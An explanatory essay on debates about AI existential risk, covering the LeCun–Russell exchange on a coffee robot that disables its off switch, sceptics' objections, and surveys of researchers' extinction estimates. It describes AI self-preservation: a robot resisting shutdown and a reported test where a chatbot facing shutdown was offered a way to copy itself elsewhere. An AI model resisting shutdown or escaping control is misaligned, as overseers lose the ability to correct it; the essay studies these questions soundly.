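Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then led AI research at Facebook, objected to the idea that machines would have a motive to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They compared intelligence to horns, a useful adaptation that doesn't make an animal want power. Orangutans, for example, are clever but mostly live alone. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, so dominance seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. LeCun and Zador added that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

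The essay makes a good argument against *The Terminator*, but the argument doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which guards its power supply without any instinct. Commenters made this objection under LeCun's post announcing the essay, and Russell, Zador and Yoshua Bengio joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange, which is probably the most detailed public argument on the subject between leading AI researchers before ChatGPT.

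Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He modeled it as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent choosing actions to collect reward. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 0.99. If it also has a button that disables the person without penalty, pressing the button raises the expected reward to 1. The best policy is to press it, however small the chance of being switched off.

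LeCun answered that he understood this perfectly well, but that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would kill people too, but engineers include brakes. In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.02 for disabling a person reduces the value of pressing the button to 0.98, so the robot does better by not pressing it. Zador pointed out that the possibility of retaliation has a similar effect. Attacking is a mistake for the robot if it carries more than a 1% risk that someone will stop it.

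Both repairs work for the button, but they fail if the robot can also lock the kitchen door and nobody thought to set a penalty for that. Locking the door then brings the full reward of 1. Zador gave an example of this problem without meaning to. He argued that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put "an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch". Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

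The dispute was therefore about whether designers could foresee enough of these cases, or correct the objective in time when they had missed one. LeCun thought correction would be fairly easy, because societies had used laws for millennia to correct the objectives of people and companies, and engineers could edit a machine's objective directly. He gave the example of Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this example proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and LeCun had said that only extremely stupid people would do that.

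They were both right about Facebook, which used a bad objective and then replaced it. But Facebook's software had no ability to prevent the correction, so the case doesn't show whether engineers could correct a system that did.

LeCun also said that a machine built solely to neutralise a rogue one would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. If an AI became too clever for people to set its objectives, he said, an equally powerful AI could set them instead. He compared this with a technique for generating images in which one neural network makes fakes while another learns to detect them. Bengio, who knew the technique well, was less confident. He pointed out that if the detector stops learning, the other network ends up making a single kind of fake that gets past it, and that an AI supervising another AI might have similar blind spots.

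Bengio also tried to summarise the quarrel fairly, suggesting that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem and Russell was not. Even that would be a substantial disagreement, since a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million.

Alex Turner, who has worked on the mathematics of when machines seek power, later reviewed the debate under the pen name TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He complained that the participants should instead have been estimating how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it, given their beliefs about the objectives it might have. The coffee example supports his complaint. Russell showed that disabling a person can be optimal and Zador showed that it often isn't, but neither had a way to estimate how often it is.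 Turner did not think anyone had significantly changed their mind.

### Brooks and the grumpy machines

Rodney Brooks once directed MIT's main AI laboratory and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot. Russell quotes him as saying that any program clever enough to "subvert human society" to achieve its assigned goals would also understand the trouble it was causing people.

Russell replied that the machine might well understand that it was causing harm, but would have no reason to care if the harm fell on something people had left out of its goals. This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis again, and it fully answers Brooks if he meant only that the machine would know about the harm.

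Brooks may have had a better argument in mind. A machine that understood people well enough to manipulate a whole society would presumably also understand what they had wanted when they gave it instructions, and engineers might be able to make it act on that. Russell can hardly reject this idea, because he himself proposes a machine that works out what people want and then tries to provide it. He and Brooks would then disagree only about whether machines would do this by default.

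In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Brooks wrote that when he doubted the need to fear AGI, people told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. He thought this was no argument, since nobody knew how to build AGI or what its properties would be. People could therefore credit it with any power they liked, and no evidence could prove them wrong. He also rejected the idea that superintelligence would arrive suddenly. Long before an evil superintelligence, he expected less intelligent and less belligerent machines, preceded by "really grumpy machines" and, before those, merely annoying ones. People would change both the machines and the world along the way.

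Russell thought some arguments hardly merited refutation, including one that intelligence cannot be infinite. Brooks had similarly written that nothing in the universe is without limit, but his point was about untestable claims. Russell did not respond to that point or to Brooks's argument about grumpy machines. He could have replied that a machine need not be limitless to be more capable than people, and that experience with weak machines helps only if strong ones go wrong in similar ways.

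Both men drew on the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Russell cited it as one of the disasters that had crippled the nuclear industry after it failed to control its risks. iRobot sent six robots to the plant after the tsunami, and Brooks visited in 2014. *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* describes him watching operators steer one of the robots through a reactor building where the radiation in places would have limited a person to a few minutes a year. He thought the humanoid robots that companies showed off on stage would have been useless there. He concluded that "reality is hard", and he called it scaremongering to claim that people must take precautions now against powerful AI.

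Brooks was also unimpressed by the people working on safety. For a 2018 essay on the origins of AI, he looked up an institute east of San Francisco Bay that studied the mathematics of making AGI safe, almost certainly MIRI, and counted ten journal papers since 2001. He wrote that nearly all AI researchers wanted to make safe human-level intelligence, but that most of them understood it was a long way off.

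### "Probably" impossible, and the charge of tribalism

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) had 17 authors and was the first major report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project at Stanford. Its overview, reproduced in AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

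Russell was astonished that serious AI researchers were publicly claiming that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. To his knowledge, none had done so before, and they were doing it during very rapid progress. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report offered no argument or evidence for the claim. He suspected that the main reason for it was "tribalism", an instinct to unite against what researchers saw as attacks on AI.

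He was right that the panel gave no reason for the sentence, but he read a lot into it. The panel was contrasting real AI with frightening films, and a race of superhuman robots is much more specific than a machine that outthinks people. The claim was not entirely new either. Arthur Samuel had said in *Fortune* in 1964 that there was practically no chance of a reasonable facsimile of the brain.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell rebutted this by pointing out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, but that would not protect chimpanzees from humans.

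Remarks by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on the AI100 panel, gave the charge of tribalism more support. In a passage that Russell quotes, he compared people who fear killer robots to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. When people don't know what a technology will do to them, he wrote, "our fearful minds fill in the details". He also complained that predictions of doom often ignored benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, went further, saying that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars.

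Russell pointed out that Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky, who could not be called ignorant of computers, had all raised concerns. He compared calling such people Luddites to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a fission reaction. He also argued that people build AI because it has benefits, and that there would be no benefits if they failed to control the risks. After Chernobyl, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate.

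This fully answers the accusation of Luddism but only partly answers the point about benefits. It leaves open how long people should wait for cures and safer cars if safety research is slow. In 2019 that hardly mattered, because Russell was asking researchers to change their methods, not to stop. He ended his chapter with a joke that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem without panicking or banning anything. That claim stopped being true in 2023, when he signed a letter asking for a pause.

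Russell's charge of tribalism fits Etzioni and Zuckerberg fairly well, since both treated a warning about AI as an attack on it. It fits the others badly, because people defending their own group don't usually criticise it or warn about the harm its work could do. Ng expected AI to put people out of work faster than industrialisation had. LeCun and Zador warned of AI weapons and widening inequality. Brooks spent much of his time attacking his own field, including the press offices that exaggerated its results. Russell was also guessing at motives, which is roughly what he had objected to in Etzioni.

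### Who changed their minds

On the back cover of Russell's book, Judea Pearl credited it with making him worry about people's ability to control superintelligent machines. His few lines of praise don't show which of its arguments persuaded him.

By the end of the 2019 debate, Bengio had accepted most of Russell's logic. He said it was not clear that people could solve the problem of misaligned values, though it seemed reasonable to think they would, and he liked Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about their objectives. He also worried that a single greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous AI even if the technical problem had a solution, a risk the others had mostly passed over. His reservation was about timing. He wrote that such machines were "not for tomorrow", although it was not too early to start thinking about them.

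In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he and others now thought it could come within two decades, possibly within a few years. Geoffrey Hinton had told the *New York Times* in May that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Hinton also came to think that digital minds had an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of the same model can share whatever one of them learns.

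Both men's main reason was that they had changed their estimate of the date after seeing what the latest systems could do, rather than a new argument about goals or off switches. Their main objection had therefore been closer to Ng's than to LeCun's.

Turner, who reviewed the 2019 debate and was known for his theorems about power-seeking, later became more critical of the case for existential risk. In 2024 he published a post titled *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Researchers rarely criticise arguments so close to their own work, though Turner did not dismiss the risk altogether.

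LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, kept his view after they began to issue warnings, and repeated his old objection in remarks to the *Financial Times*. In remarks quoted in CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he said that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. Like the orangutan example, this is meant to show that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. It doesn't address the coffee robot argument, in which a robot resists being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee, not because it wants to dominate anyone.

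Melanie Mitchell also remained sceptical, for a different reason. She and LeCun argued the sceptical side in a debate against Bengio and Max Tegmark. A commenter in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against*, writing from memory, said she called the risk "ungrounded speculation" because earlier fears about technology had proved exaggerated. A poor record of past predictions is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but it is weak evidence against a specific argument about why this technology differs.

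### The objections in 2026

Sceptics still make LeCun's argument about survival. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher rather than an AI researcher, used the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to make it in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, published in March 2026 (Boudry, 2026). *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, Human Progress's summary of the essay, describes instrumental convergence as drawing too close an analogy with living things. This gets the argument wrong, because Omohundro derived his robot's behaviour from its goal, not from biology. The summary also makes a better point, that people can give a well-designed system goals that are conditional and under outside control. This is LeCun's case for safeguards, which depends on the safeguards working.

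Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email about its imminent shutdown, which also described how it could copy itself to another server. Hinton commented, "They want to survive like we do". When the magazine asked whether he really meant a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would see what it needed.

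His explanation is better than his slogan. The researchers had supplied the overriding goal, the threat and the escape route, so the test is poor evidence that chatbots want to live. But it is a fair illustration of Omohundro's argument, which doesn't assume that they do. LeCun and Zador were probably right that machines have no evolved instinct to survive, but wrong to think this refuted the argument.

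The incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and September 2026 are stronger evidence against LeCun's claim that only incompetent designers would lack proper safeguards. These companies employed some of the best engineers in the field and had strong commercial reasons to avoid embarrassment, yet their systems still caused trouble. People did find out and were able to step in, as LeCun had predicted.

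Ng's objection has aged worst. Translation programs no longer support his point about how badly machines learn, and few researchers would now speak of hundreds of years. The sceptics' claims about timing have become much more modest. Gary Marcus wrote in 2014 that the danger was many decades off, but his *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* predicted only that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He may still expect it to take far longer, but a two-year forecast is not a reason to delay safety research.

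Brooks has conceded the least. He once told the interviewer Martin Ford that nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect, so he wasn't afraid of superintelligence arriving soon. In the summer of 2026, he kept his forecasts that no robot would seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048, or have any real idea of its own existence before 2050 (Brooks 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He may well be right about robots, but a program can break into a computer without these qualities, so his forecasts could all come true without reducing the risk.

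His older point about grumpy machines has held up better, because the incidents of 2026 involved systems far short of superintelligence and gave engineers and governments some of the early experience he had predicted.

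## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

In the most recent large survey, from December 2024, half of the AI researchers who replied put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10% or more. A quarter put it at 1% or less. Most of these researchers have never debated Russell or LeCun in public, so a survey is about the only way to find out what they think. But roughly nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and journalists have often misread the results.

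### Who counts as an expert?

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to an existential catastrophe.

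On average, respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 18%. The average was 24% among people from the AGI conferences and 8% among the most-cited authors. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies and the most-cited authors 29, so the overall average gave more weight to people who already took AGI seriously.

Oren Etzioni objected to this sample in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. He polled 193 distinguished senior researchers, all fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 replied. He asked when they expected superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. According to the article's headline, experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

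Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right, because a fellow who expected it in 30 years and thought it would kill everyone would have answered "more than 25 years" and counted as unworried. Bostrom, who allowed that such machines might be decades away, could have given the same answer. Etzioni still had a point about the sample, since the 8% from the most-cited authors was less than half the figure people usually quoted.

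In the spring of 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced ChatGPT a few months later. About 36% agreed that AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This figure can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because "plausibly" is a weak word and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

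### Four rounds of nearly the same questions

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research organisation AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team writes to every author it can reach who has published at certain leading conferences and journals, rather than judging who is an expert. The team used two of these venues in the early rounds and six from 2023. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are easier to compare with each other than with other surveys.

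| Round | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 10% on the general question |

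High-level machine intelligence here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a far more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom's.

Grace's team has asked about extinction in two ways. In a question introduced in 2016, respondents imagine that high-level machine intelligence exists and divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, respondents give a single probability for one of three versions, assigned at random. The first version covers progress in AI that wipes out humanity or leaves it without power in an equally lasting and serious way. The second covers the same outcomes within 100 years, and the third covers them when caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

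*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the 1,321 people who answered the general version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The version with the 100-year limit also had a median of 5%, but the version about losing control had a median of 10%. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so no one gave contradictory answers, but researchers apparently give higher numbers when the question describes how things would go wrong.

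The preprint for that round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), called it the largest survey of its kind. The team collected answers for the next round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gave a detailed account in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general question the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reported the same median and a rounded mean of 18% in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

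These researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who chose a *much* slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

### Why the mean and the median differ

Suppose nine researchers give these answers, in per cent: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80. The median is the middle answer, 5. The mean is the total, 144, divided by nine, which is 16. Both are close to the real figures for 2023.

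The mean and the median differ because the answers are lopsided. Nobody can answer below 0%, so an unworried researcher lowers the mean only a little, while one who answers 80% raises it a lot. The mean of the other eight answers is 8%.

Now suppose that the researcher in the middle goes from 5% to 10% and nobody else changes their mind. The median doubles, but the mean rises by barely half a point, to 16.6. Something like this probably happened between 2023 and 2024, when the real median doubled and the real mean rose by only two points. People like round numbers and rarely answer 7% or 8%, so the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. A headline saying that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled would be accurate about the median but would exaggerate how much researchers' views had changed. The two rounds also had different respondents, and the response rate fell from 15%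 to 10%, so some of the change may come from who replied.

The spread of the answers is more informative than either average. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania pointed out that the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in the 2024 round were 1%, 10% and 25%, and concluded that the field "can't agree on anything". That goes a bit too far, since three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%, a risk few people would accept from a new power station. One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Another noted that some optimists surely expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. If so, their low estimates partly reflect that expectation, and nobody should use them to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

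### How the press misread the 5%

A median of 5% means that half the respondents gave 5% or more. Scientific American got this right even in a hostile article, but other outlets did not. IFLScience called the 5% the "mean prediction", although the mean was more than three times as high. At least one outlet wrote that only about 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. That mistake is worse, because it confuses a probability with a share of people and makes worried researchers seem rare. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

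Even that last figure has circulated with the wrong wording. In a passage that IFLScience quotes, the study says that up to 51.4% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10 percent chance". This cannot be right, because the median for that version would then have been above 10%, and no version had a median that high. The phrase should have been "at least 10 percent", and the difference matters because many people must have answered exactly 10%.

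Journalists also exaggerated in the other direction. Pillay (2024) wrote in *Time* that researchers' views vary widely but "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". Portfolio reports that in the next round 72% wanted more or much more of this research, so more than a quarter did not.

The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, but the most common simplification is to call the answers the chance of extinction. AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Grace suspects that many weren't thinking much about literal extinction, because some respondents wrote in other disasters and researchers she has talked to often say they worry more about other things.

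### Criticisms of the surveys

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made two main complaints about the 2023 round. It connected AI Impacts with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity, and it objected that asking about extinction suggests the idea to people. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told the magazine that he had read the questions and declined to take part.

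Grace has answered these and other criticisms. She says that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team has no reason to please anyone, and that much of the budget goes on paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. On the wording, she points out that half the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before extinction came up. This shows that the questionnaire is not only about doom, but it does not really answer the complaint that the questions are suggestive, because all the respondents eventually had to put a number on extinction, including those who had never thought about it.

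Another common criticism, that hardly anyone had answered the extinction questions, comes from a misunderstanding of the survey's design. The team assigns three versions of the question at random, so each version has only a fraction of the respondents, but about 95% of respondents answered one of them. Dropout was also low, with 95% of those who answered anything reaching the last page. Grace calculated that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

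Researchers who never started the survey are a bigger problem, because worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. However, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and just 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, which is the best evidence that activists did not produce the overall result.

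People who answer surveys may still differ in other ways from people who ignore them. For the median of everyone invited in 2024 to be below 1%, fewer than 47% of those who ignored the invitation would have to put the risk at 1% or more, compared with at least 75% of those who replied. A gap that large would be surprising but possible. A much smaller gap would bring the median from 10% back to 5%, so the rise since 2023 is less certain than the finding that typical researchers see more than a negligible risk.

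The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Grace's team found that people with first degrees from Asia replied less often than average, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. The team also thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

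Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether people mean 5% when they write it. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of a full six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

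Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give about the same numbers as the rest, or slightly higher ones. These points make a simple typing error unlikely. But a belief that can change almost a millionfold with the question's format is not very firm, and nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on Grace's respondents.

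AI researchers' forecasts of dates are unstable. In 2024 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. That gap is 56 years, compared with 69 in the previous round. The two dates should be close, since machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job.

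Grace argues that the forecasts are worth having even if they are unreliable, a point on which she makes no claim. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the surveys show that this is false. Rough numbers are good enough for that purpose, but much less suitable for calculating, say, how many billions to spend on prevention. Nobody could score a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to do it, but forecasters can score themselves on smaller questions. For instance, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* give a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. People will be able to check that forecast in 2040.

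### What researchers say without a prompt

Cian O'Donovan of University College London and his colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, about one and a half times as many as Grace's largest survey. According to Portfolio, only about 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. O'Donovan's team concluded that AI researchers are more "normal" than their public image suggests, and wanted researchers to work with policymakers on harms that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones.

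Critics of the AI Impacts surveys could cite the 3% figure, and Grace's supporters could cite the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more. Both figures can be true because the first measures salience and the second measures agreement.

Grace's results are similar when she asks about other worries. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Existential risk was well down the list in both surveys, but it looks far less marginal when researchers can choose several worries than when they have to name one.

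The two teams' methods also differ. Grace notes that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, and that the London team chose whom to invite and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. Her point about the response rate is fair, although her own team's rate was only 10%. Her complaint about exclusions is weaker now, because her team dropped 23% of its own replies in the following round. It had a good reason, since those people should never have been invited.

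### Do researchers know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why researchers disagree, which none of these surveys explains. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies (about 10%). Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Others were PhD students or Field's LinkedIn contacts, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field carried out the study.

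Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had distilled from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The results look contradictory at first:

- 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks
- 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control
- 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks
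- 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about
- 35% agreed that people can always just turn AI systems off
- 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time

Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about the risks and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because the 77% is closer to a measure of how many respondents considered the concern legitimate than of how many accepted the case for existential risk.

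Field found two clusters of belief among respondents. In the first, people see AI as a controllable tool. Those who think future systems will have no goals of their own also tend to think the risks are overstated, expect the off switch to work and want AGI sooner. In the second, people see AI as an uncontrollable agent, and those who believe in self-preservation drives also tend to worry about catastrophe and prefer caution.

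These clusters are loose. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level the answer to one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have held a mixture of the two views. The figures for separate professions are even less reliable. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so they almost certainly come from seven people.

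Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. The table shows the percentage who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% | 80% |
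| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% |

Nearly two thirds of the experts Field surveyed did not know what instrumental convergence was, fifteen years after Russell and Norvig's textbook described an example of it, Omohundro's chess program. Field overstates this in the abstract, writing that only 21% had heard of the term. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.

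Some respondents must have accepted the conclusion of instrumental convergence without knowing the term, because half of them expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what the idea predicts. Similarly, more than 40% did not know the term "empirical risk minimisation", though most of them had surely trained models that way, by choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

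The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety terms. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggested scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The causation could easily run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who find the idea silly. Some of the gap also comes from the safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and chose that work because they were worried. Of the roughly 26 respondents who knew scalable oversight well, about four (15%) agreed with the statement about switching AI off. The safety researchers' average on that statement was so low that none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, excluding them raises the share to about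 21%. That still leaves a gap of 20 points, but it depends on the answers of four people.

Other evidence also counts against Field's suggestion. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after they read a short passage about the risks. In Grace's far larger survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else, which is hard to explain if ignorance keeps estimates low. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about technical machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. The correlations are too weak to give either argument much support. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated, for example, was −0.23.

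Field seems to have made the same mistake as the newspapers when summarising earlier work. The paper says that in the AI Impacts survey the median expert answered 2061 and "10% answered 2026". Grace's team reports the year by which respondents see a 10% *chance* of high-level machine intelligence, not the year that 10% of them chose.

### Smaller and more worried groups

People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, the organisers surveyed attendees who lead organisations in the field or shape its thinking. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. These respondents have studied the question far more than the typical conference author, but they also chose their careers because they already thought the risk was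 high. A survey can't separate the effects of study from those of selection. An interest in the subject is enough to produce a high figure. The audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard gave a median of around 50% before the event began.

In the autumn of 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high. Grace's survey probably includes too few people like them, but Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

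Some other recent surveys covered outcomes less severe than extinction. MIT researchers questioned 272 experts, including policy advisers as well as AI researchers, in three rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. An event could count as a catastrophe if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

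In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. According to Playtech's headline, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reported that more than half wanted to slow *or stop* it. Both figures can be correct if slowing and stopping were separate answers. Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly ten points either way.

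In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put Grace's question about the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in the title matches the human median from December 2024. The models' answers are not independent evidence, because language models learn from what people have written, including many articles about Grace's surveys.

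## What does the public believe about the risk?

About a third of American adults think there is a high risk that AI will cause human extinction. Nearly two thirds see at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity, and nearly three quarters are concerned that it could threaten human survival. Pollsters collected all three figures within about a month in the autumn of 2026, and the figures differ mostly because the questions were different.

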